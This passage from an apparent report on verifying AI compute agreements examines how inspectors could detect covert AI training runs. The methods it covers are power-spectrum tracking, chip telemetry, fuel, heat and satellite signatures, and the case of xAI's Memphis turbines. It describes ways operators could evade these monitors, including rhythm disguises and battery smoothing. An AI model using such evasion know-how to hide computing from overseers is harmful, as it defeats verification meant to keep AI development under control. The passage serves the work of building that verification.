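Comparing a campus's energy use with its declared computing gives an inspector a less reliable check than comparing a smelter's energy use with its tonnage, because the energy used per operation varies far more than the energy used per tonne of aluminium. On the A100, the number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and the values of the numbers being multiplied changed it by nearly another factor of two.

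The meter records only total energy, so the inspector has to allow for the highest amount that the declared work could honestly have used:

*Hidden operations ≤ (most energy honest work could use − energy it did use) ÷ energy per hidden operation*

Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Combining the two limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that even a perfect power meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a worst case that real schedules may never reach. But when they ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without, the hidden work amounted to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

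The bound falls to 0.059 if the inspector re-runs the declared work on trusted chips, knows the clock speed the operator used, and assumes that the hidden work resembles the layers of an ordinary language model. But no inspector can reliably read the clock speed today, and re-running the work hardly helps without it.

Even a fraction of 0.059, if it applied to a campus with 740,000 H100s, would allow about 3 × 10^26 hidden operations in 90 days, enough for three of the training runs in question. Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and don't claim that the fraction applies to a building full of newer chips. Still, the comparison probably doesn't get easier when the operator can also choose how to spread work among hundreds of thousands of chips.

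### The rhythm of training

Training and inference also differ in how their power varies from moment to moment, and here the inspector does better.

When thousands of chips train one model, each works on its own share of a batch of data. In the compute phase, the chips run the data through the model and then work backwards to calculate how the model's numbers should change. In the communication phase, they exchange these results so that all of them can make the same update. The chips draw less power while they wait for one another. This cycle, or iteration, repeats with each batch and takes about a second. The regular rise and fall in power is called the iteration cadence.

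*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this pattern from published measurements. Compute phases fill 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% between them. A 50 MW cluster could therefore dip by as much as 15 MW once a second. Grid engineers also worry about such swings, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes a real trace among its examples of training load. It also describes a faster flicker, at 5 to 30 cycles per second, within the compute phase.

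Inference normally has no comparable rhythm. The servers add and remove users' requests at every step, so their power use fluctuates irregularly.

The difference is clearest in a power spectrum. Any fluctuating signal is a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies, and the spectrum shows how strong each wave is. Frequency is measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Irregular fluctuations spread over many frequencies, while a repeating cycle is concentrated at one and produces a narrow peak, called a line. A constant load appears only at zero frequency, so it doesn't affect the rest of the spectrum.

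The line drifts in frequency because every iteration waits for the slowest chip. One overheating chip or congested cable slows the whole cluster, sometimes by tens of per cent and for anything from seconds to hours. Over several minutes the drift spreads the line across the spectrum, so a simple test for a sharp peak, which would find a steady line, misses it.

### Following the line with a power meter

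Kimpson and colleagues designed a tracker that follows the line as it drifts, in their October 2026 paper *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They borrowed the method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves, where a faint tone also wanders in pitch. It works on five minutes of readings from a meter outside the operator's control:

1. Subtract the average power, which leaves only the fluctuations.
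2. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
3. Calculate the spectrum of each frame between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, in 23 narrow frequency bins.
4. Divide the strength of each bin by the median strength in that frame, and take the natural logarithm. The result, the contrast *L*, is high where something stands out. Using the median of the same frame stops a general rise in power from looking like a line.
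5. Find the path through the frames, one bin per frame, that collects the most contrast without jumping about.

The score of the best path is:

*V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]*

Here *N* is the number of frames, *kⱼ* is the bin that the path occupies in frame *j*, and *λ* is the penalty for moving by one bin between frames, which the researchers set to 1. The maximum is over all possible paths, of which there are about 10^49. The standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best one exactly by keeping only the best route to each bin in each frame.

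Suppose the path passes through bins 20 times as strong as the median and moves by one bin in half the frames. Its score is its contrast, ln 20 or 3.0, minus its average penalty of 0.5, which gives 2.5. In irregular noise, the path can pass through occasional strong bins, but the penalty for jumping between them lowers its score. One trace of simulated inference scored 0.73. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.91, which 1% of the simulated recordings without a large training run exceeded.

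At that 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them. It detected all 200 runs when the cadence's typical wander was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% when it was 1.5 Hz. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence but only 23% when the cadence wandered by 0.4 Hz.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second lowered it to 32%, because each reading then covered one whole high phase and one whole low phase of the one-second cycle, making the readings nearly identical. The simulated meter had no filter to remove fast fluctuations before sampling, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second. An inspector buying equipment should ask for ten readings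 a second.

Revenue meters are far too slow for this, but a phasor measurement unit, a grid instrument that takes many readings a second, could be fast enough.

The tracker detected every training run even when other AI jobs shared the meter and training made up only 20% of the AI load, the lowest share the researchers tried. To keep a 50 MW cluster at or above that share, each meter should cover at most 250 MW, so a 1,000 MW campus needs at least four meters. If the operator spread the cluster over several buildings, its share at each meter would fall, but all the meters would show the same rhythm at the same time, which an analyst could look for.

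Training may be easier to tell from inference on a big campus than in the simulation. When many groups of servers handle requests independently, their power fluctuations partly cancel, so 100 equal groups together fluctuate only about ten times as much as one. The power draw of chips training together rises and falls in step, so their swings add up in full. The simulation modelled all the inference as a single group, which probably made it noisier than it would be on a real campus.

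### What it costs to hide the rhythm

An operator who knows about the tracker can deliberately disturb the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to do this, across 46 settings, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise they found hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

Training lasts much longer than five minutes, so the operator has to evade detection for a whole run. Raising an alarm whenever a single recording exceeds the threshold would produce too many false alarms. There are 288 five-minute recordings in a day, so at a 1% false-alarm rate an innocent campus would set off about three alarms daily.

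The researchers instead keep a running product. For each recording, they calculate *p*, the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high, and multiply the product by 1 ÷ (2√*p*). A middling recording, with *p* = 0.5, multiplies it by 0.7, while one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000, which would take five recordings in a row with *p* = 0.01. This rule keeps the chance of ever accusing an innocent site at about one in 1,000, provided that its false alarms are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms.

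Against the best disguise, the rule detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would probably never have been detected, because their evidence did not build up on average. Against the next-best disguise, the rule detected every run within six hours.

Both disguises make the model learn less from the same amount of computing. In training experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, the better disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, and the other needed 267% more. Tuning the training settings separately for the disguised and undisguised runs reduced the 93% to 81%. The model was tiny by current standards, so the extra computing needed at full scale could be quite different.

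If it is anything like as large, disguising the rhythm of a training run's power use would make its total load easier to detect in a factory. A 10^26 run that needs 50 MW for 90 days would need 97 MW with the best disguise and 184 MW with the other. At the 500,000-tonne smelter, where the detection limit is 68 MW, 50 MW is below the limit and 97 MW is well above it. The operator could instead train at 50 MW for 174 days, but would then have to stay hidden for almost twice as long.

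A campus operator who replaces declared inference doesn't face that squeeze. It simply takes more chips away from its customers.

### Innocent rhythms and flattened loads

All these results, including the 96% figure, are predictions from simulated power data. Measurements from whole facilities are proprietary, so Ko and Zhu could check their training model only loosely against public traces and engineers' experience, and Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves. Measuring a single chip is a poor substitute, because a chip working alone never has to wait for others. On one busy A100, the rhythm therefore changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. The researchers plan to measure real training on many chips with an outside meter.

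The tracker also detects a rhythm that other loads can share with training, so it can mistake them for training. The researchers tested five loads that repeat like training but produce no trained model, and their classifiers labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. Two of them could easily occur at a site where no training takes place: a scientific program that repeats the same calculation about once a second, and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. Another was a control circuit that adjusts power up and down. The A100 has such a circuit, with a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. It should matter less in a large cluster, since thousands of these circuits aren't synchronised.

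An inspector with access to a site could record the harmless lines in its power spectrum in advance and discount them later, as gravitational-wave researchers do with lines from their own instruments. This doesn't help much on a campus that may legally train small models or fine-tune existing ones, because that work produces real training lines. The tracker can't be used to estimate reliably how big the run behind a line is, and the energy comparison, which was meant to do that, does it badly.

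Batteries are a bigger worry because they could hide the training cycle without slowing it. If a battery discharged in each compute phase and recharged in each communication phase, the meter would record a flat load with no spectral line. The operator would have to buy power electronics large enough for the whole swing, lose some energy in every cycle, and replace batteries as they wore out, since a 90-day run would put them through nearly 8 million cycles.

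Many operators may pay to smooth their power draw even if they have no training to hide. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to grid connection rules that limit how much a large load may oscillate. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists the usual remedies as changes to software, chip firmware that smooths the swings, and batteries or capacitors in the racks. In *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026), a simulated combination of batteries and supercapacitors kept an AI data centre's draw mostly between 120 and 130 MW and suppressed its fluctuations near 0.5 Hz. A flat load is therefore poor evidence that an operator is hiding training, and it will also become less useful for ruling training out as smoothing spreads.

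Kimpson and colleagues reply that the meter can be moved between the energy store and the chips, where it would record the load before smoothing. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge at the rhythm it cancels. This is reasonable for one large battery beside a building. If the storage is inside the racks, the inspector needs meters there too, and a 50 MW cluster has about 500 racks. The parties to an agreement that relies on rhythm should decide where the meters go before operators install the smoothing equipment.

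### Sensors at the chip

Inspectors with that much access could measure individual chips, which gives them more to work with than a building's total.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models, and their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. One reading a second is too slow to follow training's rhythm through a building's meter, but the classifier had eight other signals besides power. The readings reveal nothing about the model or its data, which should make them easier for a host to accept.

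The study then went through five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. The classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. Its detection rate was 43% to 87% against the hardest disguises it hadn't seen, which were designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it. Training spread over several chips was much harder to disguise, with at least 99.6% detected, because the chips also have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging, since any run that matters to an agreement would use thousands of chips.

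But the readings come from the operator's own hardware. An operator who controls the software can report false ones, so the method needs tamper-resistant chips that don't yet exist in this form.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a chip closely related to the H100. The probe took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their classifier was 97% accurate across 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. It caught the hardest disguise 48% to 88% of the time when it had not seen that disguise before. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

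Both classifiers learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a monitor on an H200 only what the declared work looks like, so that it flags anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Its main weakness is that it relies on a recording of the declared work. If inspectors leave an innocent kind of work out of the recording, the monitor raises constant alarms, which they will notice. But it can later miss hidden training if the operator trains a model while the inspectors are recording. Testing the monitor with known training exposes some of these failures but not all.

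| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site meter, 2 or more readings a second | Simulated data centre | 96% to 100% detected | 27% of five-minute recordings, 87% of runs within a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings, 1 a second | Nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on power cable, 10 million a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
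| Kimpson | Probe on power cable, 200,000 a second | One H200 | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged | Can miss everything if the operator corrupts the reference |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because accuracy also counts innocent work that the classifier labels correctly. They also don't show how false alarms add up across many chips. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 740,000 chips would produce 84,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for thousands of chips triggering them at the same time.

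Inspectors wouldn't need a probe on every chip. If a forbidden run uses 5% of a campus's chips, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one chip from the run. The operator decides which chips do what, so this works only if the operator can't tell which chips the inspectors are monitoring.

### A smelter or a furnace behind the same meter

At a factory, the cluster's power rhythm has to be detected against the load of heavy machinery. A 150 MW cluster beside 800 MW of smelting is 16% of the total load, which is below 20%, the lowest share Kimpson and colleagues tested. A 50 MW cluster would be 6%.

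The comparison is less discouraging than it looks, because the rest of the load in the simulation consisted of other AI jobs, including smaller training runs with their own rhythms. A smelter runs its cells on a nearly constant current, and only the part of its load that fluctuates about once a second can mask the line.

A rough calculation shows how much a smelter's power would have to fluctuate to hide the cluster's line. If a 150 MW cluster dips by 30%, or 45 MW, in each cycle, its line has a strength of about 16 MW (as a root mean square, the usual average for a fluctuating quantity). If the smelter's own fluctuations were spread evenly over the tracker's 23 bins, they would have to total about 50 MW to leave the line only 2.5 times as strong as the background, which is near the detection threshold. It would be unusual for a smelter's power to jump by 6% every second, so the tracker would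 probably work there. Still, somebody should record a real smelter at ten readings a second before an inspector relies on it.

An arc furnace's power, by contrast, flickers as scrap shifts and melts beneath the arc, and much of that flicker can fall in the band that the tracker searches. By the same calculation, a 50 MW cluster's line has a strength of about 5.5 MW, and 17 MW of irregular fluctuation would hide it. That is a little over a quarter of the 60 MW drawn by the furnace described earlier, and an unsteady arc could plausibly fluctuate that much while the scrap is still solid.

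The 15-minute gaps between melts, however, give the inspector about 65 five-minute recordings a day without the arc. The rolling mill may still be running then, and its power use also fluctuates, so the longer maintenance stoppages are better. The inspector could also put a second fast meter on the furnace's transformer and subtract its readings from the site's total. The two meters need closely matched clocks, because an error of even a fraction of a second would leave much of the flicker in the result.

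## Private generation that bypasses the grid

A meter on the grid connection can't record electricity that a site generates for itself. Suppose an 800 MW smelter has its own 1,200 MW coal plant. If the plant burns more coal and sends another 150 MW to a cluster on the same site, the utility's readings don't change. Sealed meters on every line into the site would also miss the cluster, because its power is generated inside the site.

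If the agreement allows it, inspectors should also seal meters onto the generator terminals, upstream of where the plant draws power for its own coal mills, fans and pumps. A plant of this size may have only three or four generators. The plant's own equipment might use 6% of the output, or about 50 MW when the plant is generating 800 MW. A cluster wired into the same supply would make the plant look slightly inefficient. Without meters on the generators, inspectors have to estimate the plant's output from its fuel and exhaust.

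### Who already generates their own power

Chinese smelters commonly own power plants. S&P Global's *China faces an uphill path to directly connect renewable producers, consumers* (2025) reports figures from the state-backed research group Antaike on aluminium production, which used 582.4 TWh of electricity in China in 2024, or 5.9% of national consumption. About 57% of that electricity came from captive coal plants (plants that belong to the smelters they supply). This implies an average captive output of about 38,000 MW, and a 150 MW cluster would increase it by 0.4%.

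AlCircle's *Aluminium nears 46Mt, exceeds 45Mt cap* implies a self-generated share of 57%, the same as Antaike's. It lists the share as 28.4% because it counts all the electricity twice, once by fuel and once by whether the smelter made it or bought it, which halves each share. Other industries also have captive plants. IHS Markit's *The End of Cheap Electricity* (2018) put China's captive coal capacity at 142 GW at the end of 2017.

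American data centres have taken up private generation much more recently, mainly because a grid connection can take up to a decade. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 on-site gas plants totalling over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The market-research firm Cleanview counted 4.9 GW of this in operation and 15.8 GW under construction. In the middle of the year, *Bypassing the Grid*, by Cleanview's chief executive Michael Thomas, had found only about 2 GW in operation, three-quarters of it at xAI's two sites near Memphis. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that almost 90% of such projects worldwide were in the United States.

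Thomas traced the plants through air permits, company filings and satellite images. Air permits were especially useful because they often list the turbine models. They are less dependable in places like Ohio, where a 2025 law allows approval in 45 days with no public notice or hearing. Press coverage can't replace them, since one of the largest of these plants recently began operating with almost no media attention, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*.

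### The fuel for 150 MW

A generator's fuel use follows from its output and efficiency:

*Fuel = megawatt-hours × 3.6 ÷ (efficiency × gigajoules per unit of fuel)*

A 150 MW load uses 1,314,000 MWh in a year. The table assumes that a coal plant turns 36% of its fuel's energy into electricity, a simple gas turbine 35%, and a combined-cycle plant, which also runs a steam turbine on the exhaust heat, 55%. It also assumes that coal contains 23 gigajoules per tonne and gas 0.036 gigajoules per cubic metre.

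| Plant | 150 MW for a year | Rate of delivery | 50 MW for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 570,000 tonnes | one 5,000-tonne train every three days | 47,000 tonnes |
| Simple gas turbines | 375 million m³ (280,000 tonnes) | 1.0 million m³ a day | 31 million m³ |
| Combined-cycle gas | 240 million m³ (180,000 tonnes) | 0.65 million m³ a day | 20 million m³ |

A coal train every three days would be conspicuous at a site with no reason to burn coal. An 800 MW smelter with a captive coal plant already burns about 3 million tonnes a year, so the cluster would raise its deliveries by 19%. A 50 MW training run would need 47,000 tonnes, which is less than six days of the smelter's normal supply, and the operator could take it from the stockpile without ordering more. Counting trains would not work at a plant fed by conveyor from its own mine.

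Coal records also measure electricity less accurately than a meter does. If the inspector's figures are uncertain by 2% for tonnage, 3% for the coal's energy content and 3% for the plant's efficiency, the generation estimate is uncertain by 4.7%, or about 38 MW. Combining this with the 23 MW uncertainty in how much power the smelting should have used gives 44 MW. The smallest detectable cluster is then about 130 MW, compared with 68 MW when meters record the smelter's whole supply.

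Gas is easier to measure, because it usually arrives through one metered pipe, but harder to see. At 40 times atmospheric pressure, a pipe about 20 cm wide can carry enough gas for 150 MW of simple-cycle turbines. Once the pipe is buried, only the valve and metering station remain above ground. Construction is harder to hide than the finished pipe. Thomas reports that New Mexico blocked a planned pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant that would serve an OpenAI and Oracle data centre. Without a pipeline, a 150 MW site would need nearly 40 road tankers of liquefied gas a day, assuming each carries 20 tonnes.

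As with the electric utility, a state that controls the gas supplier can alter its records.

### Stacks and cooling towers

A site with its own power plant also gives off far more heat than the cluster would alone. To supply 150 MW, a coal plant at 36% efficiency burns about 417 MW of fuel and loses 267 MW as heat through its stack and cooling system. The chips release the remaining 150 MW as heat inside the computing halls.

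A captive coal plant already has stacks and cooling towers for the smelter, so their presence does not reveal a cluster. Vapour above a tower shows that a unit is running but not whether the plant is supplying 800 or 950 MW, so counting the running units works better. If the 1,200 MW plant has three 400 MW units and the smelter draws 800 MW, two units can just carry the smelter and the third can be shut down. With a 150 MW cluster added, all three have to run. A few months of satellite images that never show a unit shut down would justify asking why, though the plant might be exporting power or keeping a spare unit running in case another fails.

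Simple-cycle gas turbines don't need cooling towers. Their exhaust leaves at around 500 °C, and an infrared camera can easily tell a running turbine from an idle one.

### xAI's turbines

Elon Musk's xAI announced its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in June 2024, but was much less open about its power supply. Residents noticed gas turbines arriving, and in August the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group that opposes the turbines, asked the county for their permits. There were none, according to the chronology in the group's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. In January 2025, xAI applied for permission to run 15 turbines.

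The law centre then arranged a flight over the site with SouthWings, a non-profit that flies for conservation causes, and photographs from the flight showed 35 turbines. Memphis mayor Paul Young replied that xAI had told him it was running only 15. In April SouthWings flew again with a thermal camera, which showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*.

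Data Center Dynamics reported that xAI already had permission for 15 turbines, but the county did not approve them until 2 July 2025. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that county officials maintained the turbines had not needed a permit. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI removed 20 turbines and kept the 15 with permits after the law centre threatened to sue. The number of turbines was not a reliable guide to their output. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation that the law centre represents, said in June that satellite images showed xAI removing smaller turbines and installing three larger ones.

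Something similar happened across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a gas plant for its second data centre, Colossus 2. The first public sign that turbines were running there was neighbours' complaints about noise in November 2025. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that even portable turbines need permits. Thermal images taken nearly two weeks later showed at least 15 still running, according to DroneXL (2026). Mississippi's regulator replied that the turbines were portable equipment and exempt under state law. In March, it approved a permit for 41 turbines.

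The NAACP sued in April, alleging that xAI was running at least 27 turbines, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW, without permits. xAI argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that a federal judge rejected that argument on 30 October and that the case continues. The Justice Department had called the turbines a national security matter, but she had already refused to let it end the lawsuit. Colossus 2 had 59 turbines by July, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. In August, the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

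In Memphis, a single flight with a thermal camera contradicted a stated figure that was less than half the true one. This was possible because the turbines stood in the open and a campaign group in the United States can hire an aircraft. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can refuse overflights, and the states most able to hide a large cluster are also the most able to refuse them. A hot exhaust also shows that a turbine is running, but not how many megawatts it supplies.

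### Nitrogen dioxide from orbit

Satellites can measure a power plant's emissions without the operator's permission. Burning fuel in air produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), and satellites can measure one of them, nitrogen dioxide, from the sunlight it absorbs. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) studied the Colossus 2 power plant using TEMPO, an instrument that scans North America every hour in daylight. Nitrogen dioxide near the plant rose strongly after it began operating. To estimate emissions, the researchers rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged two weeks of images into one plume, and calculated how much gas the wind was carrying away. They calibrated the method against stack monitors at seven American power plants.

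A rough calculation suggests how small a plant could be and still show:

*Extra nitrogen dioxide per square metre = emissions per second ÷ (plume width × wind speed)*

The NAACP estimates in its lawsuit that the 495 MW of turbines could emit 1,700 US tons of NOx a year. At the same rate, 150 MW would emit about 15 grams a second. If all the NOx became nitrogen dioxide and spread across 5 km in a wind of 5 metres a second, it would add 0.6 milligrams per square metre. TEMPO's design specification allows an error of roughly 0.8 milligrams per square metre in a single reading, so one reading would not be enough to detect the increase. Averaging a hundred clear readings would reduce the error to 0.08 milligrams if the errors were independent. About 60 MW of turbines would add three times that amount.

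Pollution controls make the method much less sensitive. An anonymous online collection, *Primary documents*, quotes the Memphis permit as allowing 15 turbines to emit a total of 87 tons of NOx a year, or about 6 tons each, compared with 63 tons for each turbine in the lawsuit. With emissions a tenth as high, the smallest detectable plant would be about 600 MW. Fuel cells, which Thomas says will power the 2.45 GW New Mexico project, emit almost no NOx because they don't burn their gas.

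Background pollution can also obscure a cluster's emissions. A study reported by *TIME* and cited in the law centre's chronology found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis, but traffic or weather could cause a change that large. At a smelter with an 800 MW coal plant, the cluster's 19% would be hard to separate from a change in coal or a fault in the pollution controls. Satellite measurements are therefore most useful at a remote site whose operator claims that no generators are running.

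### Reactors, dams and solar farms

A nuclear reactor gives off no combustion gases and needs little fuel. To generate 150 MW of electricity, a typical civilian reactor would use roughly four tonnes of uranium fuel a year, which a single lorry could deliver, while a coal plant would burn 570,000 tonnes of coal.

Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, and they put the electrical output of each at tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could covertly supply hundreds of megawatts to a training run spread over many sites, though not easily. Their output figure is probably too high for a docked ship, because on most nuclear warships the steam mainly drives the propellers and the electrical generators are much smaller. A state could fit larger generators or build a naval reactor on land, but either would be a substantial project.

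A docked nuclear-powered warship normally shuts down its reactor and takes electricity from the shore. To supply a cluster, it would have to run its reactor for months, send power ashore through heavy cables, and miss its usual voyages. Producing 150 MW of electricity would also release about 300 MW of waste heat into the surrounding water, enough to warm a flow of 10 cubic metres a second by 7 °C. Thermal images could show this warming in a small harbour or river, but the heat would disperse much faster in the open sea.

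The state could instead divert power from a civilian reactor before it reaches the grid meter. It would then have to explain why a 1,000 MW reactor delivered only 850 MW for 90 days, for example by citing a turbine fault. The cooling towers or warm-water outlet would still show the reactor running close to full power.

**Hydropower.** A dam has no exhaust and hardly any waste heat, but the water is measurable:

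*Megawatts = 9.81 × cubic metres per second × metres of drop × efficiency ÷ 1,000*

With a 100-metre drop and 90% efficiency, a hydroelectric dam needs 170 cubic metres of water a second to generate 150 MW. An inspector can estimate the flow from downstream river gauges or the reservoir's level, calculate how much electricity it should have produced, and compare that with what the dam sold. If the estimate for a 1,000 MW dam is uncertain by 5%, or 50 MW, a 150 MW cluster, at three times that uncertainty, is just at the detection limit. The operator might claim that some of the water went over the spillway instead of through the turbines, but satellite images would show whether the spillway was dry.

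An existing dam with too few power lines would make good cover because it has electricity it can't sell. It also already has a road, guards and a large substation, so a cluster there would need little new construction beyond the computing halls.

Solar power is easier to see. To average 150 MW over a year, a solar farm needs panels covering roughly 15 square kilometres, plus very large batteries or another source at night. But the panels may not look suspicious, because in May 2025 China introduced rules for connecting wind and solar farms directly to industrial users. S&P Global expects aluminium smelters to be among the first to try such connections. The rules require the user to take at least 60% of the farm's output. The grid's meters would record none of the power that the farm sends directly to the site, so an inspector would need a meter on the line between them.

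## Heat, cooling equipment and other signs visible from outside

A cluster that bypasses every electricity meter still has to get rid of its heat. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a 150 MW cluster gives off about 150 MW of heat while it runs. The equipment that removes this heat usually stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it.

In a modern AI data centre, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes their heat to water, which carries it outside. Epoch AI describes two common ways to release the heat outdoors. A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which cools the rest. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator with its hot coils outdoors, where fans blow air over them. An operator can also discharge the heat into a river, though US law restricts this because hot water can harm aquatic life. Outside air alone can cool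 less densely packed computers.

The table shows roughly what each method needs, assuming that one cooling tower removes 30 MW of heat and one chiller 1.4 MW, that evaporating a kilogram of water removes 2.45 megajoules, and that river water warms by 10 °C and air by 15 °C as they pass through the site.

| Method | Needed to remove 150 MW | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 5 towers | Vapour, and 5,300 tonnes of water evaporated a day |
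| Air-cooled chillers | About 110 chillers | Rows of fans, noise |
| River water | 3.6 m³ a second | Warm water at the outlet |
| Outside air | 8,300 m³ a second | Large fans or openings in the walls and roof |

Chillers also use a lot of electricity themselves, so an operator who chooses them to save water makes the cluster's load larger.

### Counting fans and towers

Analysts can work backwards from the cooling equipment to the power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two formulas, in which IT power is the power used by the computing equipment:

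*IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*Site power = IT power × peak PUE*

Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

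At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or 30 MW per tower. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost the same total capacity. If the cooling overhead were 1.1, the building could support about 190 MW of IT power and would draw about 230 MW in total.

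Few estimates are that close. The specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch AI more cautiously claims that 80% of the model's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 150 MW, the true value would be between 107 and 210 MW four times out of five.

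Counting fans is accurate enough to show that a supposed warehouse has far too much cooling, but far too rough to find an extra 50 MW on a campus that already uses 430 MW. The count also gives only the most heat the equipment could remove, and some fans may be idle.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips yet has no obvious cooling fans outside, so a hall without visible chillers may still contain computers. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

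Epoch AI combines several kinds of evidence where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates based on cooling, chips and reported capacity range from 139 to 190 MW per building. An inspector looking at a secret site would have fewer sources, because some of the six estimates came from companies that had no reason to hide anything.

By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. This was up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten had cited. But Epoch AI finds most sites through news reports, company announcements and existing databases before it looks at satellite images. Its coverage is therefore weak evidence of how well satellites would find a site that nobody had mentioned.

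### Recognising a data centre without a tip

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested something closer to that search with his *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which identifies data centres from satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Those four were the only sites in the sample below 10 MW.

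Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total number of sites, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If the sample contained 20 sites above 10 MW and the classifier found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 sites, it could be at most 3%. They also don't say how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres, which would decide whether anyone could use it to search a whole country. They acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and assumes nobody is deliberately hiding the site.

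A plausible explanation for the limit is that large cooling towers are only economical above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW cluster fits in about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower beside such a small building is unusual. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. At 1 MW, the operator would probably use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, the cluster fits in a 12-metre container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units.

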